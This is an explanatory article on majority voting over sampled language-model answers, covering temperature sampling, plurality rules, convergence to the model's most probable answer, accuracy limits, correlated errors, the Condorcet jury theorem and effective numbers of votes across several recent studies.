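# Majority voting over sampled language-model answers as a decision rule

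## What is majority voting over sampled answers?

Majority voting over sampled answers is a method in which a program sends a language model the same prompt several times and returns the most common final answer. Researchers usually call it self-consistency, or simply the vote. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, counts it among the most widely used techniques for improving a model's answers without retraining.

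Majority voting was first used on questions that have one right answer, such as arithmetic problems. Engineers now also use it to make decisions, such as whether to approve a piece of code or which move to make next. In these cases the vote is a decision rule, and it can be compared with the standard theory of rational choice, under which an agent should maximize expected utility.

### Why one prompt gives different answers

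A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same text each time. Sampling instead picks the next token at random, with more probable tokens picked more often.

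A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. In the form that Xiao and Zhu (2026) give in their textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, the probability of the next token $y_i$ is

$$\Pr(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) = \frac{\exp(u_{y_i}/T)}{\sum_{y' \in V} \exp(u_{y'}/T)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<i}$ the text so far, $u$ the logit of a token, $V$ the vocabulary and $T$ the temperature. Take two candidate tokens with logits 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the first has a probability of 0.73. Halving the temperature raises that to 0.88, and doubling it to 2 lowers it to 0.62. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Developers often also cut off the unlikely tail of the vocabulary, by sampling only from the $k$ most probable tokens (top-$k$) or from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total (top-$p$).

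Each token becomes part of the context for the next, so a small early difference can change the rest of the text. Two samples may set up a problem differently and end with different answers, or they may reach the same answer through different steps.

For a given prompt at fixed settings, then, every possible final answer has some probability of coming out of a single run. These probabilities make up the answer distribution, and the most probable answer is its mode. If $r$ stands for a reasoning path, $a$ for the answer at its end and $q$ for the prompt, the probability of an answer is the sum over all the paths that lead to it:

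$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{r} P(r, a \mid q)$$

There are too many paths to list, but a program can estimate the sum by sampling some of them. *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models* (2025) describes self-consistency as an estimate of the distribution of answers from sampled pairs of path and answer. Changing the temperature or rewording the prompt generally changes this distribution, even for the same model.

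### Sampling and counting

The program sends the prompt $m$ times. Each time the model writes out some reasoning and states an answer. The program extracts the answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, drops the reasoning, and returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for each answer, and the formula picks the answer with the most votes.

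Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, and one of their examples shows why it can help. The task is to find how far Henry travels between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Under greedy decoding, Google's model PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. In one sampled path, it subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60 and got 25. In another, it placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20, and also got 25. Those two samples would outvote a third that repeated the greedy mistake.

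Answers must be extracted and matched before they can be counted. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues used a parser that reads the first number after the words "The answer is". Free text is harder to match because a program that compares exact strings will count "Jan 2023" and "January 2023" as different answers. *D-Mem* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI agents, has a language model group answers by meaning. Because ordinary majority voting lacks such a step, *Semantic Voting* (2025) describes it as limited to tasks whose answers can be matched exactly, such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

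The name "majority voting" is slightly wrong, because an answer needs only a plurality to win, meaning more votes than any other answer. Suppose five samples of the bike question gave 25, 40, 25, 35 and 45. The formula returns 25, which has two votes while every other answer has one, even though a majority would take three. Most American elections also use a plurality rule, as Texas Politics' *Not So Simple Majorities* explains. The winner always has a majority when there are two possible answers and an odd number of valid votes, but with many possible answers it can fall far short. For example, an answer could win a 40-sample vote with four votes if no other had more than three.

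Some systems require a majority. *D-Mem* samples three answers and accepts one only if at least two agree. Otherwise, it reports that it found no consensus. The plurality formula selects the most common answer, however few samples support it, and needs a further rule only to break ties.

### The first results

In 2022 the usual way to make a model reason was chain-of-thought prompting, which shows the model worked examples so that it writes out intermediate steps before answering. Researchers generally paired it with greedy decoding because they thought a question with one right answer called for the model's single best attempt. Wang and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced greedy decoding with sampling and a vote. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, lead to the same final answer more often than faulty ones do.

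They tested this on four model families, drawing 40 samples per question and averaging the results over 10 runs. The sampling temperature was 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, PaLM-540B's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

| Model | One greedy answer | Vote over 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% |
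| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% |

The improvement varied. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, PaLM-540B gained only 1.7 points. Still, voting raised accuracy across nearly all pairings of model and task, without extra training or labeled data. It required more computation, though Wang and colleagues noted that 5 or 10 samples usually brought most of the benefit. They also found that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign of uncertainty.

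One of their side experiments bears on what kind of rule this is. A plain count gives each sample one vote, but a program could instead weight each sample by the probability that the model assigned to its text. The raw probability of a text is a product over all its tokens, so it shrinks as the text gets longer, whatever the merits of the reasoning. Weighting by it brought PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K down to 59.9%. Wang and colleagues then corrected for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities,

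$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(t_k \mid q, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})\right)$$

where $t_1, \dots, t_K$ are the tokens of the sample. Weighting by this normalized probability gave 74.1%, against 74.4% for the plain count. The normalized probabilities of different samples turned out to be so close together that the weights hardly altered the tally. They did little to separate right solutions from wrong ones.

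That finding has held up surprisingly well, given how much models have changed. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by a signal of confidence, on eight open-weight models and five benchmarks. No weighting beat the plain count in any of the 280 combinations once the analysis corrected for the number of comparisons. The weighted and unweighted votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time.

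### How people use it now

Xiao and Zhu present majority voting as one of two common ways to choose among sampled solutions. The other, best-of-N, uses a separate verifier to score every solution and returns the highest-scoring one. Much of voting's appeal is that it needs no verifier, since most questions have no reliable one. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists several refinements, including one that sets the number of samples according to how hard the question looks. *Semantic Voting* describes a further use in training, where the winning answer replaces a missing correct label.

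Majority voting has become somewhat less useful as a default. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that accuracy on modern models levels off early and sometimes falls at high sample counts, and recommends saving the method for difficult problems. In *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), voting over just three samples also lowered accuracy, by 0.2 points on a commonsense test and by 2.5 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

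Some of the apparent decline in the benefit of voting arises because models now do better on their first attempt. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Althoubi found that going from one sample to eight added 1.1 points for models that reason at length before answering and 3.5 points for models that do not. But the reasoning models started at about 95%, so they had fewer errors to correct. In both groups, voting eliminated about a quarter of the errors made with a single sample.

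Majority voting has spread beyond school mathematics. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) drew 20 samples per question from most of the models it tested on clinical questions, and took the most frequent option as the answer. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), 28 models voted to approve or reject items such as computer programs and mathematical solutions.

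The most extreme case so far is MAKER, a system that uses votes to choose actions. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. MAKER plays the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the program samples a small, cheap model until one proposed move has three more votes than any other, then makes that move. It completed the 20-disk puzzle without an error.

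Voting on every step is still unusual for agents, the programs that let a model use tools to carry out a task. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran agents with search tools ten times on each of 200 questions. The ten runs contained 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences on average, depending on the model. Mehta voted only on the final answers, and voting over three runs raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.0 points.

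### When the answers are actions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates decision theory's account of how to choose an action with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The walker has two possible actions, taking the umbrella or leaving it. States are ways the world might be that affect how well each action turns out, and here there are two, rain and no rain. The walker has a credence in each state, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Each combination of action and state leads to an outcome, whose value to the walker is its utility.

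The expected utility of an action is the utility of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability and summed:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{s} P(s)\, U(A, s)$$

Here $P(s)$ is the credence in state $s$, and $U(A, s)$ is the utility of doing $A$ in that state. The formula assumes that the action does not affect which state occurs, just as carrying an umbrella does not affect whether it rains.

| Action | Rain (credence 0.6) | No rain (credence 0.4) | Expected utility |
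|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Leaving the umbrella scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If carrying the umbrella is instead worth 4, getting wet 2, and walking dry with free hands 8, the order of the outcomes and the credences stay the same. But taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The decision depends on how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better.

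Suppose the walker instead uses a program that asks a language model the same question 40 times. In 26 samples the advice is to take the umbrella, so the program returns that advice. The 26 in 40 measures how often the model recommends an umbrella, not a credence in rain. Nothing in the tally corresponds to the utilities in the table. An individual sample may well mention the misery of getting wet, or even include an expected utility calculation, but the program drops that reasoning before it counts the answers.

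Majority voting gives each sampled answer one vote, regardless of how bad the outcome would be if that answer were wrong. This isn't a problem in arithmetic, where an answer is either right or wrong. The same is largely true of the Towers of Hanoi, where each step has one correct move and a single error spoils the run. But in a choice between medical treatments, one mistake may cause a week of discomfort and another may kill the patient. Because the counting procedure contains no utilities, a program that acts on the most frequent answer might be maximizing expected utility under some unstated assumption about what the outcomes are worth, or it might be following a different theory of choice.

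## What does the vote pick as more samples are drawn?

As a program draws more samples, the vote settles on the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is right. This limits how accurate voting can become on a set of questions and explains why a large vote sometimes does worse than a small one.

### Convergence to the mode

If the prompt and settings stay fixed, each sample is a fresh draw from the same answer distribution. By the law of large numbers, the share of samples giving an answer approaches that answer's probability. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers 42 with probability 0.7 and 105 with probability 0.3. In a large batch, about 70% of the answers will be 42, so 42 will win.

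The same reasoning works for any number of answers. Let $p_1$ be the probability of the mode, $p_2$ the probability of the next most likely answer, and $\Delta = p_1 - p_2$. Suppose every answer's share of the votes differs from its probability by less than $\Delta/2$. Then the mode's share is above $p_1 - \Delta/2$ and every other share is below $p_2 + \Delta/2$. Since $p_1 - \Delta/2 = p_2 + \Delta/2$, the mode wins.

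Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the chance of a larger deviation. If $N_a$ of $m$ samples give answer $a$, whose probability is $p_a$, then

$$\Pr\left(\left|\frac{N_a}{m} - p_a\right| \ge \frac{\Delta}{2}\right) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{m\Delta^2}{2}\right)$$

The right-hand side shrinks toward zero as $m$ grows, though slowly when the top two answers have similar probabilities. Komiyama and colleagues use this bound to prove that the winner converges to the most probable answer, provided there is no tie for most probable.

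The proof does not depend on which answer is correct. Drawing more samples makes the model's most probable answer more likely to win the vote, whether that answer is right or wrong, which is why *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls plurality voting "a mode amplifier".

### Two questions with the same success rate

Suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly with probability 0.35. On the first question, three wrong answers have probabilities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20. On the second, two wrong answers have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.20. If the program breaks ties at random, the chance that the vote is right changes with the number of samples as follows.

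| Samples | Errors at 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20 | Errors at 0.45 and 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| 3 | 0.380 | 0.345 |
| 5 | 0.421 | 0.343 |
| 1,000 | above 0.999 | about 0.0002 |

With 1,000 samples, the correct answer to the first question gets 350 votes on average, and the most common wrong answer gets 250. The standard deviation of that 100-vote lead is only about 24, so the wrong answer almost never catches up. On the second question, the wrong answer leads by 100 votes on average, and the correct answer wins about once in 5,000 attempts. The problem is hard to detect with only five samples, because the vote's accuracy has dropped by less than a percentage point.

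The model is wrong 65% of the time on both questions, but the questions differ in whether its errors agree with each other. In *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, Liu (2026) proves that this difference can decide the outcome of the vote when there are three possible answers. For any success rate between one third and one half, the vote's accuracy goes to zero as samples accumulate if all the errors fall on a single wrong answer, and to one if they split evenly between the two wrong answers.

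Stored results that mark each sample only as right or wrong would look the same for both questions in the table. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026), which analyzes 1.4 million outputs from recent reasoning models, concludes that such labels generally do not determine the vote's accuracy or the benefit of drawing more samples. If the results also record how many samples gave each answer, an evaluator can compute the exact accuracy of a vote over fewer samples by averaging over all subsets of that size.

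### The limit on accuracy

On a single question with a unique mode, the vote's accuracy tends to 1 or to 0. Over a set of questions, it therefore tends to the share of questions whose mode is correct. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, write this limit as

$$\pi_{\text{mode}} = \Pr_q\left[a_q^* = c_q\right]$$

where $a_q^*$ is the mode for question $q$ and $c_q$ is the correct answer. The number of samples does not appear in the formula. A developer who wants a higher limit has to change the answer distribution itself, for example with a better model or a different prompt.

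Bay and Yearick compared this limit with what they call coverage, the share of questions on which at least one sample is correct. Coverage can only rise as a program draws more samples. If the model's most likely answer to a question is wrong, drawing more samples makes the correct answer more likely to appear at least once but less likely to win the vote.

They measured the difference on samples that other researchers had released. One release contained 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem, all from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. At least one answer was correct for 88% of the problems, but the accuracy of the vote levelled off at 45% by about 64 samples.

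| Model and benchmark | Samples per problem | One sample | Vote | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 256 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Voting helped in all three cases, and it helped a lot on MATH-500. Much of that gain came from problems like the first question above. The correct answer had more than half the samples on only 20% of MATH-500 problems. On roughly another 25%, it won with less than half because the errors were scattered over many different answers.

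The last column shows what a program could achieve if it could always recognize a correct answer. It isn't a reliable measure of the model's ability, because a correct answer can turn up by luck. On a four-option test, a program that guesses at random will hit the correct option at least once in 16 tries 99% of the time. Luck is a less likely explanation for correct answers in open-ended mathematics, but some of those lose the vote too. On 6.6% of problems in the MATH-500 results of *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, the model produced the correct answer at least once but produced a wrong answer more often.

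Voting can raise average accuracy modestly while lowering accuracy on most individual questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond from two small models that do not reason at length. For each question, he compared the expected accuracy of one sample with that of the 64-sample vote.

| Model | One sample | Vote over 64 | Questions on which voting lowered accuracy |
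|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.342 | 0.369 | 56.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.273 | 0.313 | 65.7% |

The average rose because the gains were larger than the losses. If a single sample answers a question correctly 20% of the time, voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 20 points but can raise it by up to 80. Qwen's largest gain on a question was 66 points, and its largest loss was 47. Llama's results deserve less weight, because random guessing on this test would score 0.25.

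Bahuguna also found that when the winner had at least 75% of the votes, it was correct 52.5% of the time for Qwen and only 28.6% for Llama. The winner's share of the votes converges to the mode's probability, which measures how consistently the model gives that answer. Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that this share tracked accuracy well on easier tests. But GPQA's wrong options were written to be plausible, and a model can choose the same wrong option very consistently.

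### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (2024), Chen, Davis and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice physics questions first rose and then fell as the number of votes increased. They attributed this to the test's mix of easy questions, on which more votes help, and hard ones, on which more votes hurt. Liu has since worked out exactly which accuracy curves such a mix can produce when each question has two possible answers.

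Let $q$ be the chance that one sample is right on a particular question, and let $M_w(q)$ be the chance that a majority of $2w-1$ samples is right, so that $w$ correct samples are just enough to win. Adding two samples can change the result only if the vote was one short of flipping. When $w-1$ of the first $2w-1$ samples are correct, two more correct ones turn a loss into a win. When $w$ are correct, two wrong ones turn a win into a loss. The difference between these two chances is

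$$M_{w+1}(q) - M_w(q) = (2q-1)\,\bigl(q(1-q)\bigr)^{w}\,\binom{2w-1}{w}$$

The factor $2q-1$ makes the change positive when $q$ is above one half and negative when it is below. The factor $q(1-q)$ determines how long the change continues. It is largest at one half, so the change continues for many more samples on a question with $q$ near one half than on other questions.

One of Liu's mixtures shows how the vote's accuracy can rise and then fall as more samples are drawn. A sample is right with probability 0.8 on 60% of the questions and with probability 0.3 on the other 40%.

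| Votes | Accuracy on the easy 60% | Accuracy on the hard 40% | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.216 | 0.624 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.163 | 0.630 |
| 7 | 0.967 | 0.126 | 0.630 |
| 11 | 0.988 | 0.078 | 0.624 |
| 21 | 0.999 | 0.026 | 0.610 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.600 |

Each two votes added raise accuracy on the easy questions and lower it on the hard ones. The chance that a sampled answer is correct is further from one half on the easy questions, so their gains come early and then run out. From one vote to three, the gain on the easy questions is 1.7 times the loss on the hard ones, weighted by the number of questions of each kind. This ratio falls by about a quarter with every two votes added. It is just below 1 for the step from five votes to seven, so overall accuracy peaks at five. After that, further losses on the hard questions slowly cancel everything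 that voting had gained.

The limit of 0.600 is the share of questions whose mode is correct, consistent with Bay and Yearick's formula. They call this limit the "modal ceiling", but it is a ceiling only when the vote uses very many samples. Here, a vote over five samples scores above it.

The mixture's accuracy returns to its starting point by coincidence, and other sets of questions end up lower. In another of Liu's examples, a sample is right with probability 0.9 on 70% of the questions and 0.4 on the rest. Accuracy starts at 0.750, peaks at 0.789 with five votes and then declines to 0.700. In a third set, accuracy starts at 0.750, dips to 0.738 with five votes and eventually climbs to 0.792. In both cases, a developer who tried one, three and five votes would draw the wrong conclusion about large votes.

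A developer can't tell from single-sample accuracy alone how much voting will help. Suppose the accuracy is 75%. If the model is always right on three quarters of the questions and always wrong on the rest, voting changes nothing. If it instead has a 75% chance of being right on each question, a vote over three samples raises accuracy to 84%, and a very large vote raises it to nearly 100%.

*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) finds that two samples per question can show whether a three-sample vote will beat a single sample. A developer draws both samples on a set of questions that have two possible answers, one known to be correct, and records whether each sample is right. If exactly one is right more than twice as often as both are wrong, the three-sample vote is certain to be more accurate on average than a single sample. The condition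 applies to the true frequencies, so a small test set leaves some room for error.

A set of questions can fail this test even though voting helps. In the mixture of 0.8 and 0.3, exactly one of two samples is right 36% of the time and both are wrong 22% of the time, so the set fails, but three votes are still more accurate than one. A small trial also doesn't settle what a very large vote would do. As votes are added, accuracy approaches 100% if the model's success rate is 0.51 on every question, but 0% if it is 0.49. With a handful of votes, these two cases are almost impossible to tell apart.

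These results put the dividing line at a success rate of one half because they allow only one wrong answer. With $K$ possible answers and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the line is $1/K$, or 0.25 on a four-option test. When errors are uneven, no single line exists, as the two questions with a success rate of 0.35 showed.

### Results on reasoning models

Most reasoning models still gain from voting on hard problems. Komiyama and colleagues collected at least 80 answers per problem from 11 open-weight models on up to four benchmarks to estimate the accuracy of an infinitely large vote. The estimate was higher than single-sample accuracy in every reported pairing of model and benchmark. Results for four of the models are shown here on GPQA Diamond and on AIME 2025, a set of 30 math competition problems.

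| Model | AIME 2025, one sample | AIME 2025, limit | GPQA Diamond, one sample | GPQA Diamond, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.643 | 0.833 | 0.658 | 0.727 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.744 | 0.900 | 0.642 | 0.722 |
| MetaStone-S1-32B | 0.747 | 0.800 | 0.670 | 0.707 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 0.858 | 0.900 | 0.720 | 0.732 |

Qwen3-30B and GPT-OSS-20B, the two best-scoring models on AIME 2025, have the same limit of 0.900, although Qwen3-30B starts 11 points ahead. This limit means that each model's most common answer was correct on 27 of the 30 problems. GPT-OSS-20B gave those correct answers less consistently, so voting raised its score more. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-30B gained barely a point. Its most common answer was wrong on more than a quarter of the questions, and a larger vote would not help with those.

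Althoubi isolated the effect of reasoning by running the same Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, fewer than half of the samples were correct on 13.6% of problems, down from 36.9% with it off, averaged over two model sizes and five benchmarks. Voting can therefore go wrong on fewer problems. But when the models made mistakes, they repeated the same wrong answer more often with reasoning on, which makes it easier for an error to become the most common answer. The two effects roughly cancelled out in overall accuracy.

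Voting can raise accuracy by only a few percentage points on tests where models already answer nearly every question correctly. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave several leading models of 2025 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test and drew five samples per question. Voting raised accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0% for GPT-5, from 97.1% to 98.0% for Claude Opus 4, and from 97.6% to 98.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

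Ku considers these gains too small to matter in practice, but they look larger as a share of the first sample's errors. GPT-5's first sample was wrong on 28 questions, and the vote corrected 18 of them without changing any correct answer to a wrong one. Ku also reports that on the questions these models missed, they typically chose the same wrong answer all five times. For GPT-5, this can be true only of the ten questions the vote still got wrong, because the correct answer won on the other 18. Five identical errors suggest that the wrong answer is the mode on those ten questions, and if it is, a larger vote will keep returning it.

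## Are the samples independent, and what do shared errors do?

Repeated samples from one model are independent once the question is fixed. Across a set of questions, though, they tend to be wrong on the same ones, because all samples for a question come from the same answer distribution. The classic argument for trusting a large majority requires a stronger kind of independence than this.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

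That argument goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published the first jury theorem in 1785. Dietrich and List (2004) state its modern form in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. A jury chooses between two verdicts, one of which is correct. Each juror votes for the correct verdict with the same probability $p$, above one half, and the votes are independent given which verdict is correct. The probability that the majority is right then approaches 1 as the jury grows. If each juror is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of 13 is right 94% of the time.

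The theorem has two premises, competence ($p$ above one half) and independence. Independence means that an observer who already knows the correct verdict learns nothing about one juror's vote from the votes of the others. Dietrich and List show that this easily fails. If an observer knows that a defendant is guilty but sees the first ten jurors vote to acquit, the observer will suspect that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit too.

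### Independent on one question, correlated across many

When a program sends the same prompt repeatedly at fixed settings, one wrong answer does not make the next more likely to be wrong. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, treat this as the clearest case of independent votes. They add that a change in the prompt, the model version or how the provider serves the model can break the independence.

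Errors are no longer independent for an observer who doesn't know how hard the question is. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and a model is right with probability 0.9 on three quarters of the questions and with probability 0.1 on the rest. A single sample is right 70% of the time. If the first sample on a randomly chosen question is wrong, the question is probably one of the hard ones, so the second sample is wrong 70% of the time. If errors were independent across the whole set, that figure would be 30%.

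The correlation between two samples on the same question measures this effect. Let $\theta$ be the chance that one sample is right on a given question, and let $s$ be the average of $\theta$ over all questions. Then

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{s(1-s)}$$

In the example, the variance of $\theta$ is 0.12 and $s(1-s)$ is 0.21, so the correlation is 0.57. It would be 0 if all questions were equally hard for the model, and 1 if the model always got some questions right and the others wrong.

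As the number of samples grows, the vote's accuracy approaches 75%, the share of questions on which the model is usually right. Condorcet's theorem with $p = 0.7$ would predict that a very large vote is almost always right, but it requires samples to be both independent and competent, meaning right more than half the time. The example never meets both conditions at once. Samples on any single question are independent, but on a quarter of the questions they are not competent. Pooling all the questions makes the average sample competent, but the pooled samples are not independent.

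### Why published correlations range from 0 to 1

Bay and Yearick measured both kinds of correlation. To measure correlation within a question, they checked whether the small Llama model's success rate on each MATH-500 problem varied across five separate runs more than chance would predict. It hardly did, and the correlation was about 0.0007. The correlation between questions was 0.40 on the same data, and 0.41 to 0.61 for two larger Llama models on two sets of math problems.

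The two quantities combine in a simple identity. If $r_w$ is the correlation within a question and $r_b$ the correlation that comes from differences between questions, then the total is

$$r = r_b + (1 - r_b)\,r_w$$

On the MATH-500 data this gives 0.402, and a direct calculation gives 0.401. Almost all of the correlation arises because some problems are harder for the model than others.

Li and Hai's *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* reports a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84 between the errors of one model sampled repeatedly. They calculated the correlation across items, so it should be compared with Bay and Yearick's 0.4 to 0.6 rather than their 0.0007.

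Part of the remaining gap arises because the correlations are measured on different scales. Li and Hai assume that each vote depends on whether a hidden, normally distributed score falls below a cutoff, and they estimate the correlation between these scores, called the latent correlation. It is larger than the correlation between the votes themselves. For two agents that are each right 80% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an observed correlation of about 0.37. Converted to the latent scale, Bay and Yearick's figures are roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

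The rest of the gap probably comes from the task. Li and Hai's models had to approve or reject an item in one word, without reasoning first, at a temperature of 0.7. Under those conditions a model nearly always repeats its verdict, and a majority of three samples was barely better than a single sample. When five of the models reasoned before voting on a fact-checking task, the latent correlation on false claims fell from 1.00 to 0.80. That is close to the range Bay and Yearick found with models that also wrote out their solutions.

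| Comparison | Scale | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|
| One model, same question (Bay and Yearick) | Observed | 0.0007 |
| One model, across questions (Bay and Yearick) | Observed | 0.40 to 0.61 |
| One model, one-word verdicts, across items (Li and Hai) | Latent | 1.00 (median) |
| One model, with reasoning, across items (Li and Hai) | Latent | 0.80 |
| Models from different families, across items (Li and Hai) | Latent | About 0.6 |

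### Effective votes

Survey statisticians have long had a way to express what correlated observations are worth. People in one household tend to give similar answers, so ten interviews in a single household tell a pollster less than ten interviews in ten households. If $n$ votes each have variance $s(1-s)$ and every pair has correlation $r$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{s(1-s)}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)r\bigr]$$

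An average of independent votes would have the same variance if their number were

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

This is the effective number of votes. It equals $n$ when the votes are uncorrelated, but if $r$ is positive it cannot exceed $1/r$, however many votes there are.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Each pair already had labels from a hundred people, and Kohli took the most common label as correct. All the judges received the same prompt and ran at a temperature of zero.

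Over the 36 possible pairs of judges, the average correlation between errors was 0.391. The nine judges were therefore worth

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

effective votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth less than 2.6. The figure also fits Li and Hai's measurements. The judges were right about 68% of the time on average, and at that accuracy a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an observed one of about 0.40.

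Kohli also simulated a panel whose judges kept their individual error patterns but voted independently. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real panel and 71.8% for the best single judge. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but independent voting would have produced fewer than one such item.

Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree. A judge that disagrees with the most common human label on such a pair may have a reasonable minority reading. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. It was worth 1.99 votes on RewardBench, a test with fixed correct answers in which judges choose the better of two responses.

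The number of effective votes measures how precise an average is, not how often a majority is right. Sasahara and colleagues give an example with three advisers in which all three are right together 50% of the time, exactly two are right 30% of the time, and none is right 20% of the time. Each adviser is right 70% of the time and the correlation is about 0.52, so the three amount to about 1.5 effective votes. But their majority is right 80% of the time, slightly more often than the 78.4% for three equally accurate independent advisers.

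The formula's result also depends on how the samples are used. A developer estimating a model's average accuracy on a benchmark gains little from sampling one question thousands of times, because at a correlation of 0.5 those samples are worth at most two independent ones. But a program looking for the model's most common answer to one question can treat every sample as independent, because the correlation within the question is close to zero.

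### The error that an infinite majority leaves

Li and Hai's model of hidden scores also shows how much error survives in a very large committee. Suppose every agent is right with probability $p$ and every pair has latent correlation $\rho$. The score of agent $i$ on an item is

$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i$$

where $W$ is a component that all the agents share on that item and $\varepsilon_i$ is specific to the agent. Both follow the standard normal distribution. The agent is right if $Z_i$ is at most $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

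As the committee grows, the individual components average out and only $W$ matters. More than half of the agents are right exactly when $\sqrt{\rho}\,W$ is below $\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The probability that an infinitely large majority is wrong is therefore

$$\varepsilon^{\infty} = \Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

If each agent is right 80% of the time and the latent correlation between agents is 0.6, the ratio $\Phi^{-1}(0.8)/\sqrt{0.6}$ is $0.842/0.775 = 1.087$. This gives a majority vote an error of about 0.14, even with unlimited agents. A single agent's error is 0.20, so adding more agents removes less than a third of it.

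The result depends heavily on the correlation. Among open-weight models from different families, the middle 90% of Li and Hai's correlation estimates ranged from about 0.24 to 0.85.

| Latent correlation | Error of an infinite majority | Share of one agent's error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.04 | 21% |
| 0.60 | 0.14 | 69% |
| 0.85 | 0.18 | 90% |

When the samples all come from one model, the shared component $W$ is effectively the question. With two possible answers, the error floor is therefore the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is wrong.

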